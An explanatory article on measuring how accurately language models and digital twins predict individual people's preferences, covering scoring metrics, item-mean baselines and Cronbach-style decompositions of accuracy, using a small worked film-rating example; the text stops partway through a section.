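# Measuring how accurately AI models predict individual human preferences

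## What does it take to test a prediction of one person's preferences?

Preference prediction means stating in advance what a particular person will like, choose or answer. Online shops and film services have done this for decades with recommender systems, programs that suggest products based on customers' past behaviour. In the last few years, researchers have set the same task for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model is given information about a person and predicts how they would score a film, answer a survey question or choose between two chatbot replies. To measure the model's accuracy, a researcher needs the person's real answer and must keep it out of the model's input.

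One correct prediction shows very little about whether a model can predict an individual's preferences. Most people like ice cream, so a model can predict that a stranger likes it and usually be right without knowing anything about them. A useful test needs many people to answer the same questions, so that the researcher can compare each person's answers with everyone else's.

### A table with hidden cells

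The data for such a test form a table. Each row is a rater, a person whose ratings, choices or answers the model tries to predict. Each column is an item, such as a film, a face or a survey question. Each cell holds one rater's answer to one item. The researcher hides some of the cells, has the model fill them in, and compares the predictions with the raters' actual answers.

Netflix released a table of users' film ratings for a public contest. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) puts it at about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, of some 18,000 films by some 480,000 users, with about 99% of the cells empty. A film service wants to predict the missing ratings, but testers can't check those predictions without the actual ratings. They have to hide some of the ratings they already have from the model and compare its predictions with those.

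A much smaller table is enough to explain the method. Four raters score three films from 0 to 10. Raters A and B are young, and C and D are older.

| Rater | Age group | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | young | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| B | young | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| C | older | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| D | older | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Item mean | | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The item mean is the average human answer to one item. A rater's deviation is their answer minus the item mean. On film 1, A's deviation is +2 and C's is −1.

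The average rater gives film 1 an 8, and the two young raters, A and B, average 9. A's rating of 10 is therefore the overall average of 8, plus 1 point for being young, plus 1 point that is A's own. B's rating of 8 is the same average, plus 1 point for being young, minus 1 point that is B's own. Because B's two adjustments cancel out, B looks like someone with no particular view of the film.

A prediction can be right about some of these layers and wrong about others. General accuracy is accuracy about how people answer each item on average. In this example, they like film 1 and dislike film 3. Stereotype accuracy is accuracy about how the rater's group differs from that average on each item. Individual accuracy is accuracy about how the rater differs from both the average and their own group. For rater A and film 1, a model with only general accuracy would predict 8, a model that also had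 stereotype accuracy would predict 9, and a model with all three would predict 10.

How much of A's rating counts as A's own depends on which groups the researcher recorded. Suppose that A and C live in cities and B and D do not. City dwellers average 8.5 on film 1, so A's 10 is the overall average of 8, plus 0.5 for living in a city, plus 1.5 left over. The leftover may also be a passing mood, which the researcher could detect only by asking A again.

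Builders of recommender systems use a similar split, but add a term for how harsh or generous each rater is. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) estimate how a user named Joe will rate *Titanic*. The average over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than that, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the first estimate is 3.9. The difference between this estimate and Joe's actual rating is the interaction, his response to this film in particular. The four raters above don't differ in harshness, because each averages exactly 5, but real tables are full of harsh and generous raters. A model that has picked up Joe's harshness has information about him, but none about which films he likes.

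### Ratings, choices and survey answers

A cell can hold a rating of an item on a scale, the rater's preference between two items (a pairwise choice), or an answer chosen from a survey question's options.

Ratings carry the most information. In the film table, A, B and C all put film 1 first, film 2 second and film 3 last. If the researcher had only asked them to choose between two films at a time, all three would have made identical choices, and the researcher could not have told them apart. (D would have had to break a tie between films 2 and 3.) Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* partly because ratings can be turned into rankings but not the reverse. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries converse with 21 language models and score the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each score as a number from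 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider demands more thought than a simple choice, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may not mean the same as another's.

PRISM links every rating to a profile of the rater, which makes it valuable for testing predictions of individual preferences. But it fits the table badly because participants wrote their own opening questions, so usually only one of them read a given reply. A column with only one rating has no useful item mean, and without that mean we can't tell whether a high score reflects a good reply or an unusual rater.

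Work on chatbots mostly tests whether a model can predict which of two replies a user will choose, given some of that user's earlier choices. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the proportion of pairs in which the model scores the user's chosen reply above the rejected one, so random guessing would score about 50%. The "users" in its three benchmarks are partly artificial. One benchmark simulates them by combining existing scoring models in a different mixture for each user, and the other two construct preferences along set dimensions of response quality. A good result on these benchmarks shows that a model can recover a rule built into the data, but real people's preferences may not follow such neat rules.

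Surveys have a different weakness in that they ask about much besides preferences. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, covers attitudes to politics, religion and family, but also asks whether the respondent has a supervisor at work. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses this item to show how a model reasons from an interview. If someone mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that they probably have no job, and so no supervisor. This correctly predicts one person's answer, but the answer is hardly a preference. An overall accuracy figure for such a survey combines predictions like this with predictions of preferences.

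### What the model gets to see

A persona is the description of a rater that the researcher gives to the model. A digital twin is a language model that is given the persona of one real person and instructed to answer as that person. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), published twins differ mainly in what data goes into them and how.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares personas that contain different amounts of information about a person. The smallest is empty, so the prompt is the same for every rater and any difference between the predictions for two people is chance variation in the model. The next contains 14 demographic facts, including age, sex, education, religion, income and political party. The full persona adds the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and is about 128,000 characters long.

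Those answers come from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, for an average of 2.42 hours per person. The questions cover personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and include decisions on whether to buy 40 products at randomly chosen prices. Toubia and colleagues held back 88 questions, built the twins from the rest, and had the twins predict the missing answers. They also asked participants the same 88 questions a second time, to measure how consistently people answer. Peng and colleagues then invited the same participants into 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. This is a harder test, because the twins had to use the old answers to predict responses on new subjects.

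An interview can cover things a questionnaire leaves out. Park and colleagues had an AI voice interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. They then simulated each participant five times, using demographics, a short self-written paragraph, survey answers, the interview, or the survey and interview together. Since the people and the target questions stay the same across the five versions, a difference in accuracy probably comes from the persona, the information used to simulate each person.

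There are other ways to build a persona. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compares text that users have written with their scores on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. The procedure in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) uses the target question, but never its answer, to search the person's other answers for relevant evidence. A persona can also be a short string of numbers instead of words, which developers produce by training a model on the user's ratings.

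A fair test must remove from the persona both the answer to the target question and any near-copy of the question that would give the answer away. Park and colleagues therefore removed survey questions that overlapped substantively with the interview or with each other, and when predicting a personality item they left out all the person's answers on the same trait. Even so, the interviews state the answer to about one in ten of the scored questions, and for those the model is looking up the answer rather than predicting it. Peng and colleagues raise a related worry about well-known surveys and experiments, whose results may have been in the model's training text.

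The model's access to other people's answers to the target question (the column) matters as much as its access to the target person's own answers (the row). A recommender system uses other people's scores for the same film. One method that Koren and colleagues describe finds users who liked the films that Joe liked, then suggests other films they liked. A digital twin usually has nobody's answers to the target question. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) fitted a simple statistical model to the records behind the twins and let it learn from other participants' answers to each question. They treat its score as a reference for how much information the records contain, not as a competing result to the language model's, since the language model had less information.

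### Who needs such tests

Builders of personalised assistants have the most obvious need to predict individual preferences accurately, because their product has to suit the person using it. Yet Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that most research on personalisation tests its methods on simulated users. They brought back 530 of the PRISM participants after two years to compare four language models blind, and had another model simulate each participant in the same experiment. The simulated participants came close to the real overall ranking of the four models, but were much worse at identifying which one a given person liked best.

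A second group wants to replace survey respondents with models. Academics could try out an experiment on twins before paying for real participants, and firms could test new products the same way. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), twins answered survey questions on behalf of crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. The system accepted the twin's answer when the model's confidence exceeded 75%, which happened for 51.1% of the questions, and left the rest to the worker. Peng and colleagues mention one start-up working on this idea that raised $100 million.

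Not everyone in this second group needs individual accuracy, as Ahn and colleagues argue. A pollster who only wants each film's average score could swap the predictions for A and C without changing the averages. But someone filling in A's missing answers would then be using the predictions for C.

The third group is developers who train models on human ratings. They use a reward model, a program that learns to give higher scores to the replies people prefer, to guide a chatbot's training or select among its replies. The usual reward model pools everyone's judgements. *PerSPL* (2026) notes that this can hide systematic disagreement between users, and that a personal reward model is harder to train because it must learn from one user's limited feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of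 one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. The pooled model scores the two replies about equally, which suits neither user. Developers who want to do better need a test that shows whether a personal model has learned anything the pooled one hasn't.

### Predicting a preference and sharing it

A model can also match a rater's scores just because its own scores are the same. Suppose a researcher asks a model to score the three films itself, and it gives 10, 4 and 1. These are exactly A's scores, so a test on A alone would make the model look perfect, even though it had no information about A. If the researcher then asks it to predict C's scores and it gives 10, 4 and 1 again, it misses by 3, 2 and 1 points.

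*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) measures this kind of agreement. The study had AI models that can process images rate the attractiveness of faces, then correlated their ratings with those of individual human raters. A model's rating of a face stays the same whichever human it is compared with, so agreement here means similar taste. This agreement varied only marginally between subgroups of raters. The models were not asked to predict any particular person's ratings, so the study cannot show whether they could do so for someone who disagrees with them.

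People also make predictions by assuming that others share their preferences, which psychologists call projection or assumed similarity. This works well on raters who happen to be like the predictor, so in a sample with many such raters, it is easy to mistake for insight.

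## Which scores are used, and what can a model score without knowing the person?

Once the model has filled in the hidden cells, the researcher summarizes the quality of its predictions in a score. There are several ways to calculate one, and they can give very different results for the same predictions. In the example with four raters and three films, a predictor that knows nothing about any of the raters can look excellent on some scores by giving everyone the item means: 8 for film 1, 5 for film 2 and 2 for film 3.

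### How close are the predictions?

The hit rate is the share of predictions that match the actual answer exactly:

hit rate = exact matches ÷ number of predictions

The hit rate suits choices between options, where there are no near misses. It suits rating scales less well, because predicting 9 for a rating of 10 counts as a miss, just as predicting 0 does. The item means hit only two of the twelve ratings (B's of film 1 and C's of film 3). Predicting each film's most common rating instead (7, 4 and 1) hits six of the twelve, again with no knowledge of the raters. This works even better with yes-or-no questions. If 90% of people answer yes, always predicting yes has a hit rate of 90%.

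The mean absolute error gives credit for near misses:

mean absolute error = average of |actual answer − predicted answer|

For the item means, the twelve errors add up to 12 points, so the mean absolute error is 1.0 point on a scale from 0 to 10.

Researchers often want to average over questions with different scales, so they divide the error by the length of the scale. This gives the normalised accuracy:

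normalised accuracy = 1 − mean absolute error ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

Predicting each item's mean answer gives a score of 1 − 1/10, or 90%. *Database Report* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the Twin-2K-500 data, uses this formula for numerical answers and the hit rate for yes-or-no answers.

A high normalised accuracy can be misleading because the formula divides by the whole scale, including the parts that nobody uses. If everyone rates a film between 6 and 8 on a 0-to-10 scale, predicting 7 for everyone scores at least 90%.

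### Do the predictions rise and fall with the answers?

A correlation ignores the size of the errors and measures whether higher predictions go with higher answers. If x stands for the actual answers, y for the predictions, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the correlation is:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Researchers can calculate it along a row of the table or down a column, and the two results can differ greatly.

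The correlation along a row compares one rater's answers to different items with the predictions for that rater. The item means correlate 0.98 with A's ratings, 0.97 with B's, 0.94 with C's and 0.87 with D's, an average of about 0.94. Nearly everyone prefers film 1 to film 3, so a predictor that uses only the item means puts the films in roughly the right order for any rater. Ahn and colleagues credit Netzer and Sambandam's *Synthetic Data in Marketing Research* (2026) with separating these differences between questions from the differences between people on the same question.

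Down a column, the correlation compares different raters' answers to the same item. The item means give all four raters the same prediction for film 1, so the predictions don't vary and the correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero). In practice this counts as no ability to tell the raters apart.

Papers use "correlation" both for a figure calculated across questions for each participant and for one calculated across participants for each question. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, another version of their paper on the 19 new studies, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) point out that Park's team reported a higher correlation for its interview-based twins but calculated it the first way. Peng and Gui's team calculated its own figure the second way, so the two are not comparable.

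De-meaned R² pools the whole table into one number while removing the credit for knowing the item means. Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the answers and the predictions, correlate what remains across all the cells, and square the result:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (actual − item mean) with (predicted − item mean)]²

Suppose a second predictor knows the raters' ages. It predicts that each rater will give their age group's average ratings, which are 9, 5 and 1 for the young raters and 7, 5 and 3 for the older ones. Its predicted deviations are +1, 0 and −1 for A and B, and −1, 0 and +1 for C and D. The products of the predicted and actual deviations add up to 8. The squared actual deviations add up to 16 and the squared predicted ones to 8, so the de-meaned R² is 8² ÷ (16 × 8), or 50%.

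| Score | Item means for everyone | Group means by age |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 17% | 33% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Normalised accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Average correlation within a rater | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Correlation within a film | undefined | 0.82 for films 1 and 3, undefined for film 2 |
| De-meaned R² | undefined, counted as 0 | 50% |

Information about the raters' ages adds only three percentage points to normalised accuracy and nothing to the correlation within a rater. The scores in the last two rows do reflect this information, but neither can show whether a model has information about the person or only about the person's age group.

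De-meaned R² ignores the size of the predicted deviations, so a model that predicted a tenth of every true deviation would score 100%. Squaring also removes the sign, so a model that predicted every deviation with the wrong sign would score 100% too. A model can also raise its score just by learning which raters are harsh.

### Baselines that ignore the individual

A score means little unless we know what a predictor with no information about the person would get. The crudest baseline is random guessing. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random for the film table would give a normalised accuracy of about 66% on average. Random guessing scores 59% in Toubia and colleagues' data and 63% in Peng and colleagues' data. Always predicting the midpoint of the scale can score higher. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, this would miss by a quarter of the scale on average and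 so score 75%.

The item-mean baseline is much harder to beat. It has to leave out the person whose answer it predicts, because otherwise that answer is part of its own prediction. Without A, the average for film 1 is 7.33 instead of 8, so the baseline misses A's rating of 10 by 2.67 points instead of 2. In a table with n raters, leaving out that person makes every error larger by a factor of n/(n − 1). This raises the mean absolute error from 1.0 to 1.33 in the film table, but with 2,000 raters it would rise by only 0.05%.

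Leaving out the rating being predicted matters more for a group-mean baseline, because groups are smaller. Without A, the average of the young raters is just B's rating. Leaving out each of the four raters in turn raises the error of the group means from 0.67 to 1.33, the same as for the item means, so knowing the raters' ages no longer appears to help.

Leaving out one person at a time also gives the lowest predictions to the raters who liked a film most, because their own high ratings are missing from the average. Within one film, the predictions therefore correlate at −1 with the ratings. Ahn and colleagues instead divide the participants into five parts and predict each part's answers from the average of the other four, which nearly removes this effect in a large sample.

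They compared this baseline with language models on four public datasets. The first two are Twin-2K-500 and the set of new studies with the same panel. The third contains political attitude questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The fourth, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments. For that dataset, the model had been trained on human answers from 170 of the experiments and was tested on the other 40.

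| Dataset | Language model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| New studies with the same panel | GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| American National Election Studies | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.36 | 73.30 |

All figures are accuracies out of 100, but the exact formula varies between datasets, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable. The baseline is more accurate in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern using correlations. Among 1,567 participants in the new studies who had answered at least ten of the questions, the model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.350 with a person's answers across questions, compared with 0.415 for the other participants' average answers.

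These models are not the newest, and GPT-3 is very old. But the item mean outperforms the twins without using any information about the person. A twin's predictions can reflect a little about each person and still do worse than the item mean if they are wrong about what people answer on average.

The baseline uses other people's answers to the target question, which the language model doesn't have. According to Ahn and colleagues, Jia and colleagues left majority-answer baselines out of their evaluation for this reason. Someone who uses a model to avoid running a survey has no item means to use instead. The baseline is therefore suitable for testing whether a model's accuracy shows knowledge of individuals, but not whether the model is useful when there are no human answers.

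### How many people's answers is a model worth?

Even a few human answers can be useful. If a researcher predicts someone's answer by averaging the answers of N other people chosen at random, the expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/N), where σ² is the variance of people's answers to that item. With ten people, this error is only 10% higher than if the researcher had used the exact item mean.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, turn this kind of comparison into a measure. The equivalent sample size of a language model is the amount of data on the task that a conventional algorithm would need to predict as well as the model:

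N* = the smallest N for which the algorithm's error after training on N people ≤ the language model's error

To estimate it, they describe each person to the language model in words and record its average error. They then divide the data into blocks of N people, train the algorithm on one block and test it on everyone outside that block. They repeat this for each block and average the errors. They then increase N until the algorithm's average error is as low as the language model's.

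Gao and colleagues tried this on the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey. They gave GPT-4 facts such as a person's age, job, education, religion and state of residence. With 95% confidence, its predictions of home ownership were as accurate as those of a model trained on data from at least 590 people. The figure was at least 41 people for drinking and 17 for hourly wages. For smoking it was at least one, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 predicted any better than a model trained on one person's data.

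This measure can show differences that a hit rate misses. GPT-4 was wrong about 23% of people on smoking and 24% on homeownership, so its hit rates were nearly the same. But an algorithm needed data on hundreds of people to match GPT-4 on homeownership, and may have needed data on only one person to match it on smoking. This is probably because most people don't smoke, so an algorithm that has seen a single non-smoker and predicts that nobody smokes will usually be right.

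The equivalent sample size depends on the algorithm as well as the language model. The figures above use a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With a simpler penalised regression, GPT-4's equivalent sample size was at least 676 people for homeownership and 59 for drinking. A sufficiently bad algorithm would never match GPT-4 however much data it had, so the equivalent sample size would be infinite. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend choosing an algorithm that suits the task. Their four outcomes are facts about people's lives and habits, and the results may be quite different for tastes.

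Peng and colleagues make a similar estimate for answers closer to preferences. They calculate that XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, would need answers from about 180 participants to match their twins' correlation within items. By this standard, the twins contain useful information about how people differ, even though they are less accurate than the item mean.

### Two verdicts on the same kind of twin

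Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues built twins from the same panel's survey answers, and their headline results seem to contradict each other.

Toubia and colleagues measured accuracy on 17 tasks the model had not seen the person answer. Their twins scored 71.72%, random guessing scored 59.17%, and the participants themselves scored 81.72% when they answered the same questions again. Toubia and colleagues report that the twins reached 88% of human retest accuracy; random guessing reached 72%. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, with slightly different totals, the twins scored 72.65% and the participants' second answers scored 81.63%. Predicting each question's mean answer for everyone scored 75.56%, which is nearly 93% of retest accuracy, compared with 89% for the twins.

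Peng and colleagues found much the same accuracy, 74.8%, on their new questions. They also calculated the correlation across participants for each of 164 outcomes, and this averaged only 0.197. It was positive for 157 of the outcomes, so the twins did pick up something about individuals, but not very much. (Part of the shortfall comes from people's own inconsistency, which no model can predict.)

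Ahn and colleagues attribute the opposite verdicts to the choice of score. The tests also used different models and questions, but these differences can't be the main explanation, because Peng and colleagues got both the high accuracy and the low correlation from the same predictions. The first test mainly used GPT-4.1-mini and well-known experiments from behavioural economics, while the second used GPT-4.1 and included many questions that had never been published.

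The study's comparison of personas shows the same thing. Twins with the full survey record were not statistically significantly more accurate than twins that knew only 14 demographic facts. The demographic twins are the study's closest equivalent to a group-mean baseline, although they use the model's idea of each group instead of the group's real averages. The full record did improve correlation, most strikingly on a question about feeling a lack of control, where correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. The demographic twins already missed by only about a tenth of the scale on average, so accuracy had little room to improve. A researcher looking only at accuracy would conclude that 500 answers about a person add little.

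### What published studies have checked

Studies of language models as substitutes for human respondents rarely run the tests that would reveal this. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, of which 52 present empirical results in favour of the idea. Of those, 35 compared only averages or other group-level results with human data. Eleven also checked how the answers were distributed, such as how widely they spread. Only six, including those by Toubia's and Park's teams, compared the model's predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. All six averaged some measure of error or agreement, and none reported the score from predicting the item mean.

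The counts depend on strict classification rules. A paper that predicted one answer per person went into the group of 35, even if its aim was to personalise predictions. The review also includes some papers added by hand after the search, and it states that its collection doesn't represent the whole field. Still, the finding about the six is hard to dismiss, because those papers made the strongest claims about individuals without the one comparison that could have supported them.

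Many of the 35 may have had no need to test individual accuracy, if they wanted only averages, like the pollster. They would still need a separate test of whether the averages are right. In the new studies with the Twin-2K-500 panel, Ahn and colleagues find a correlation of 0.77 between the model's item means and the human ones, so the model predicts fairly well which questions get high answers. But its averages are off by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who wants to know how divided people are also needs the right spread, and for a typical question the predictions had only 63% of the spread of the human answers.

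Peng and colleagues report an average gap of 0.352 standard deviations between the twins' mean and the human mean. They estimate that averaging ten real people's answers would be about as accurate. So the twins may be as useful as 180 participants for telling people apart, but only as useful as ten for estimating what people think on average. The two figures can differ this much because ten answers are enough for a rough average, while learning how people differ takes far more data.

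## How is accuracy split into general, stereotype and individual parts?

A de-meaned R² of 50% in the film table could come from knowing the raters' ages or from knowing something specific to each rater. Researchers have to split the score to find out which. Psychologists developed most of the method in the 1950s, while studying what makes some people good judges of others. In a typical experiment, two people each filled in a questionnaire about themselves, then one filled it in again as they thought the other had. The closer these guesses were to the other person's real answers, the more "empathy" the researcher credited to the guesser. A digital twin does much the same task, so its score needs to be split for the same reason.

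### Cronbach's four components

In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, Cronbach (1954) showed that these empathy scores mix several abilities that need not go together. He squared the difference between each prediction and the real answer because squared errors are easier to work with mathematically than absolute ones. The better-known version of his analysis came out in 1955.

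Let x be an answer and y the prediction of it. The average of one rater's answers is x̄ᵣ, the item mean is x̄ᵢ, and the average of the whole table is x̄. The same symbols with y stand for the averages of the predictions. The mean squared error is then the sum of four components:

| Component | Formula | The error it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Elevation | (ȳ − x̄)² | Predictions are too high or too low overall |
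| Differential elevation | average over raters of [(ȳᵣ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵣ − x̄)]² | Wrong about who gives high answers in general |
| Stereotype accuracy | average over items of [(ȳᵢ − ȳ) − (x̄ᵢ − x̄)]² | Wrong about which items get high answers |
| Differential accuracy | average over cells of (y′ − x′)² | Wrong about how each rater responds to each particular item |

In the last row, x′ = x − x̄ᵣ − x̄ᵢ + x̄ is the part of an answer left after removing the rater's general level and the item's popularity, and y′ is the same quantity for the prediction. All four components are errors, so zero is the best score, even for the two with "accuracy" in their names.

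Suppose a model predicts 9, 7 and 2 for the three films for every rater. Its mean squared error is 3. Its predictions average 6 and the real ratings average 5, so elevation contributes 1. After removing that overall gap, its predictions are still too high for film 2 and too low for film 3, which contributes 0.67. Differential elevation is 0 because the model predicts the same average for all four raters, and their real averages are also equal. The remaining 1.33 is differential accuracy, which the model could reduce only by predicting different ratings for different raters.

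Cronbach's "stereotype accuracy" means knowing how people in general answer each item, which earlier sections call general accuracy. He also suggests calling it "accuracy in predicting the generalized other". It does not involve age, sex or any other social group. If a model knows that young people like film 1 more than older people do, that knowledge counts toward Cronbach's differential accuracy, as does knowledge of anything else that makes raters respond differently to the film.

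Knowing the average can easily be mistaken for insight into people. Cronbach describes an experiment in which Lorge and Diamond had judges estimate what proportion of people would pass each item of an ability test. The best judges' estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with the real figures, and the poorest judges' 0.56. After the judges learned the difficulty of a few items, the same groups' average correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.73, because the poorest judges had mainly lacked a point of reference.

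### How strongly should a predictor tell people apart?

Each of the last three components depends both on a correlation and on how widely the predictions spread. If a predictor has the average right, its squared error across raters is:

squared error = s² + t² − 2 × r × s × t

where s is the standard deviation of the real answers, t that of the predictions, and r the correlation between the two. The error is smallest when t = r × s. A predictor with a weak correlation should therefore make nearly the same prediction for everyone.

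Cronbach gives the example of a teacher who estimates pupils' IQs, which have a standard deviation of 16. Suppose the estimates correlate 0.4 with the real scores. If the teacher spreads them as widely as the real scores, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 17.5 points. That spread is too confident, because giving every pupil the class average would reduce the error to 16. The teacher's knowledge of the pupils helps most when the estimates have a standard deviation of 6.4, which lowers the typical error to 14.7.

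This helps explain how digital twins' predictions can contain information about individuals and still be less accurate than the item mean. In the 19 new studies, the twins' correlation within a question averaged 0.197, and their predictions had 63% of the human spread on a typical question. By Cronbach's rule, the best spread for that correlation is about 20% of the human spread, and anything above 39% does worse than predicting the mean for everyone. Twins with the observed correlation and spread would have a squared error about 15% higher than the item mean's, even if their average prediction for every item were exactly right. This calculation is rough because the correlation and spread figures summarise slightly different sets of questions.

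Cronbach tested his split on eight applicants for jobs as interviewers, who interviewed one another and then predicted each other's answers to eight questions about how the interview had gone. Differential accuracy looked like a stable skill, with a reliability of 0.73 across items, meaning that those who did well on some items tended to do well on others. But when he separated its two components, the spread of a judge's predictions had a reliability of 0.79 and the correlation only 0.18. Some applicants were consistently inaccurate because they consistently exaggerated the differences between people. Cronbach warns against generalising from eight applicants, but the same thing could happen in a comparison of language models if one model beats another on average error only because it makes more cautious predictions.

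### Why similar profiles can mislead

Many psychologists have compared people's profiles (their answers to all the items) using correlations, which avoid the problem of spread. But profiles can correlate highly just because they follow the item means, as all the profiles in the film table mostly do. A's ratings correlate 0.91 with B's and 0.94 with D's. Subtracting the item means reverses the order, giving correlations of 0 with B and −0.5 with D. The correlation with D becomes negative because A likes film 1 more and film 3 less than the average rater does, and D does the opposite.

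Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, attributes this difficulty to an overlap between similarity and normativeness, which is how closely a profile resembles the average one. Two people who both resemble the average person will also resemble each other. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* describes the same problem and recommends separating the average profile from each person's deviations from it.

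### The Social Accuracy Model

Biesanz's Social Accuracy Model (2010) makes that separation with a regression, which estimates how strongly the predictions follow each of two things. In the version that Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, set out, the formula amounts to:

prediction = b₀ + b₁ × item mean + b₂ × rater's deviation + error

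The slope b₁ measures normative accuracy, which corresponds to general accuracy. The slope b₂ measures distinctive accuracy, or how much the predictions reflect the rater's differences from the average. Perfect predictions give b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 1. Predicting the item means for everyone gives b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0. Predicting the group means from the film table (9, 5 and 1 for the young raters, 7, 5 and 3 for the older ones) gives b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.5.

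However, a slope of 1 doesn't guarantee perfect predictions. A model that exaggerates the age difference might predict 10, 5 and 0 for the young raters and 6, 5 and 4 for the older ones. Its distinctive slope doubles to 1, but its squared errors add up to 16, the same as for the item means and more than the 8 for the true group means. De-meaned R² is 50% for both the exaggerated and the true group means, so a researcher needs to look at the error as well as the slope or the correlation.

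Psychologists mostly use the model for first impressions. Tissera and colleagues had 547 students talk one-to-one for two or three minutes with the other students in their session, then rate each partner's personality. They compared these ratings with the partner's self-ratings on 24 items. The slopes in their analysis can vary by the person judging, the person judged and the pair. Researchers studying preference prediction could use this variation to identify which raters a language model predicts more accurately.

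A high normative slope in these studies can reflect either knowledge of the average person or a tendency to rate everyone favorably, because people on average describe themselves as having mostly desirable traits. To separate the two, Tissera and colleagues had 30 other students rate how desirable each trait is and added a third slope for desirability. In *Who Did I Swipe On?*, a study of online dating profiles, Jiwa, Elsaadawy and Carlson (2025) found a correlation of 0.94 between the average self-description and desirability, so they decided the two were redundant and renamed the normative part "Positivity". Similarly, a language model could appear well informed about the public by always choosing the most respectable answer to a survey question.

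Normative and distinctive accuracy can also move in opposite directions. *The Cost of Forming More Accurate Impressions* extends a theory which predicts that people who try to be accurate will pick up more of what is unique about someone, but their impressions will match the average person less closely. A long persona might similarly shift a language model's predictions towards the rater's peculiarities and away from the item means. A single accuracy figure could then stay the same while both parts changed.

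### Adding the rater's group

Distinctive accuracy can still come from predicting what is typical of the rater's group rather than what is particular to the rater. Cronbach cites early evidence from Gage that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger as an individual.

Ahn and colleagues split a deviation into three pieces. The person signal is a rater's stable tendency to answer everything higher or lower than other people do. The person-by-item signal is the rater's stable response to a particular item beyond that tendency, such as liking jazz more than most people but cilantro less. The rest is noise, the part that changes from one occasion to the next. Adding a term for the rater's group gives:

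answer = item mean + group's deviation on the item + rater's general level + rater's own deviation on the item + noise

General accuracy is how well a model predicts the first term, and stereotype accuracy is how well it predicts the second. Individual accuracy is how well it predicts the next two, which are the rater's overall harshness or generosity and their taste in particular items. Noise can't be separated from the rater's own deviations unless raters answer the same questions more than once.

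A researcher with a complete table can estimate the terms by taking averages in order. The item mean is the column's average. The group's deviation is the group's average for that item minus the item mean. Subtracting both from a rating leaves a remainder. The average of a rater's remainders is that rater's general level compared with their group, and whatever is still left is the rater's own deviation plus noise. For rater A, this gives:

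| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Young raters' deviation | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| A's general level | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A's own deviation and noise | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| A's rating | 10 | 4 | 1 |

We can measure how much each part matters by squaring its values and adding them up over all twelve cells. The ratings' squared distances from the overall average of 5 add up to 88. Differences between the films, which make up the general part, account for 72 of this, or 82% of the variation. Differences between the age groups account for 8, and the raters' own deviations for the other 8. Differences in the raters' average ratings contribute nothing, because everyone averages 5.

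### Scoring each part of a prediction

The researcher splits the predictions, like the answers, into an item mean, a group deviation, a general level and an own deviation, then compares each part with the matching part of the answers. Covariance measures how well the two parts agree. It is the average product of the two after subtracting each part's mean, and it is positive if the predicted part tends to be high where the real part is high.

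For the group means, the products add up to 72 for the general part, 8 for the group part and 0 for the individual part, for a total of 80. Subtracting 5 from each unsplit rating and prediction, multiplying each rating by its prediction and adding the products also gives 80. The split is exact here because the parts are uncorrelated in a complete table.

Covariance grows if a model exaggerates, so it needs rescaling. Ahn and colleagues use a measure they call recovery:

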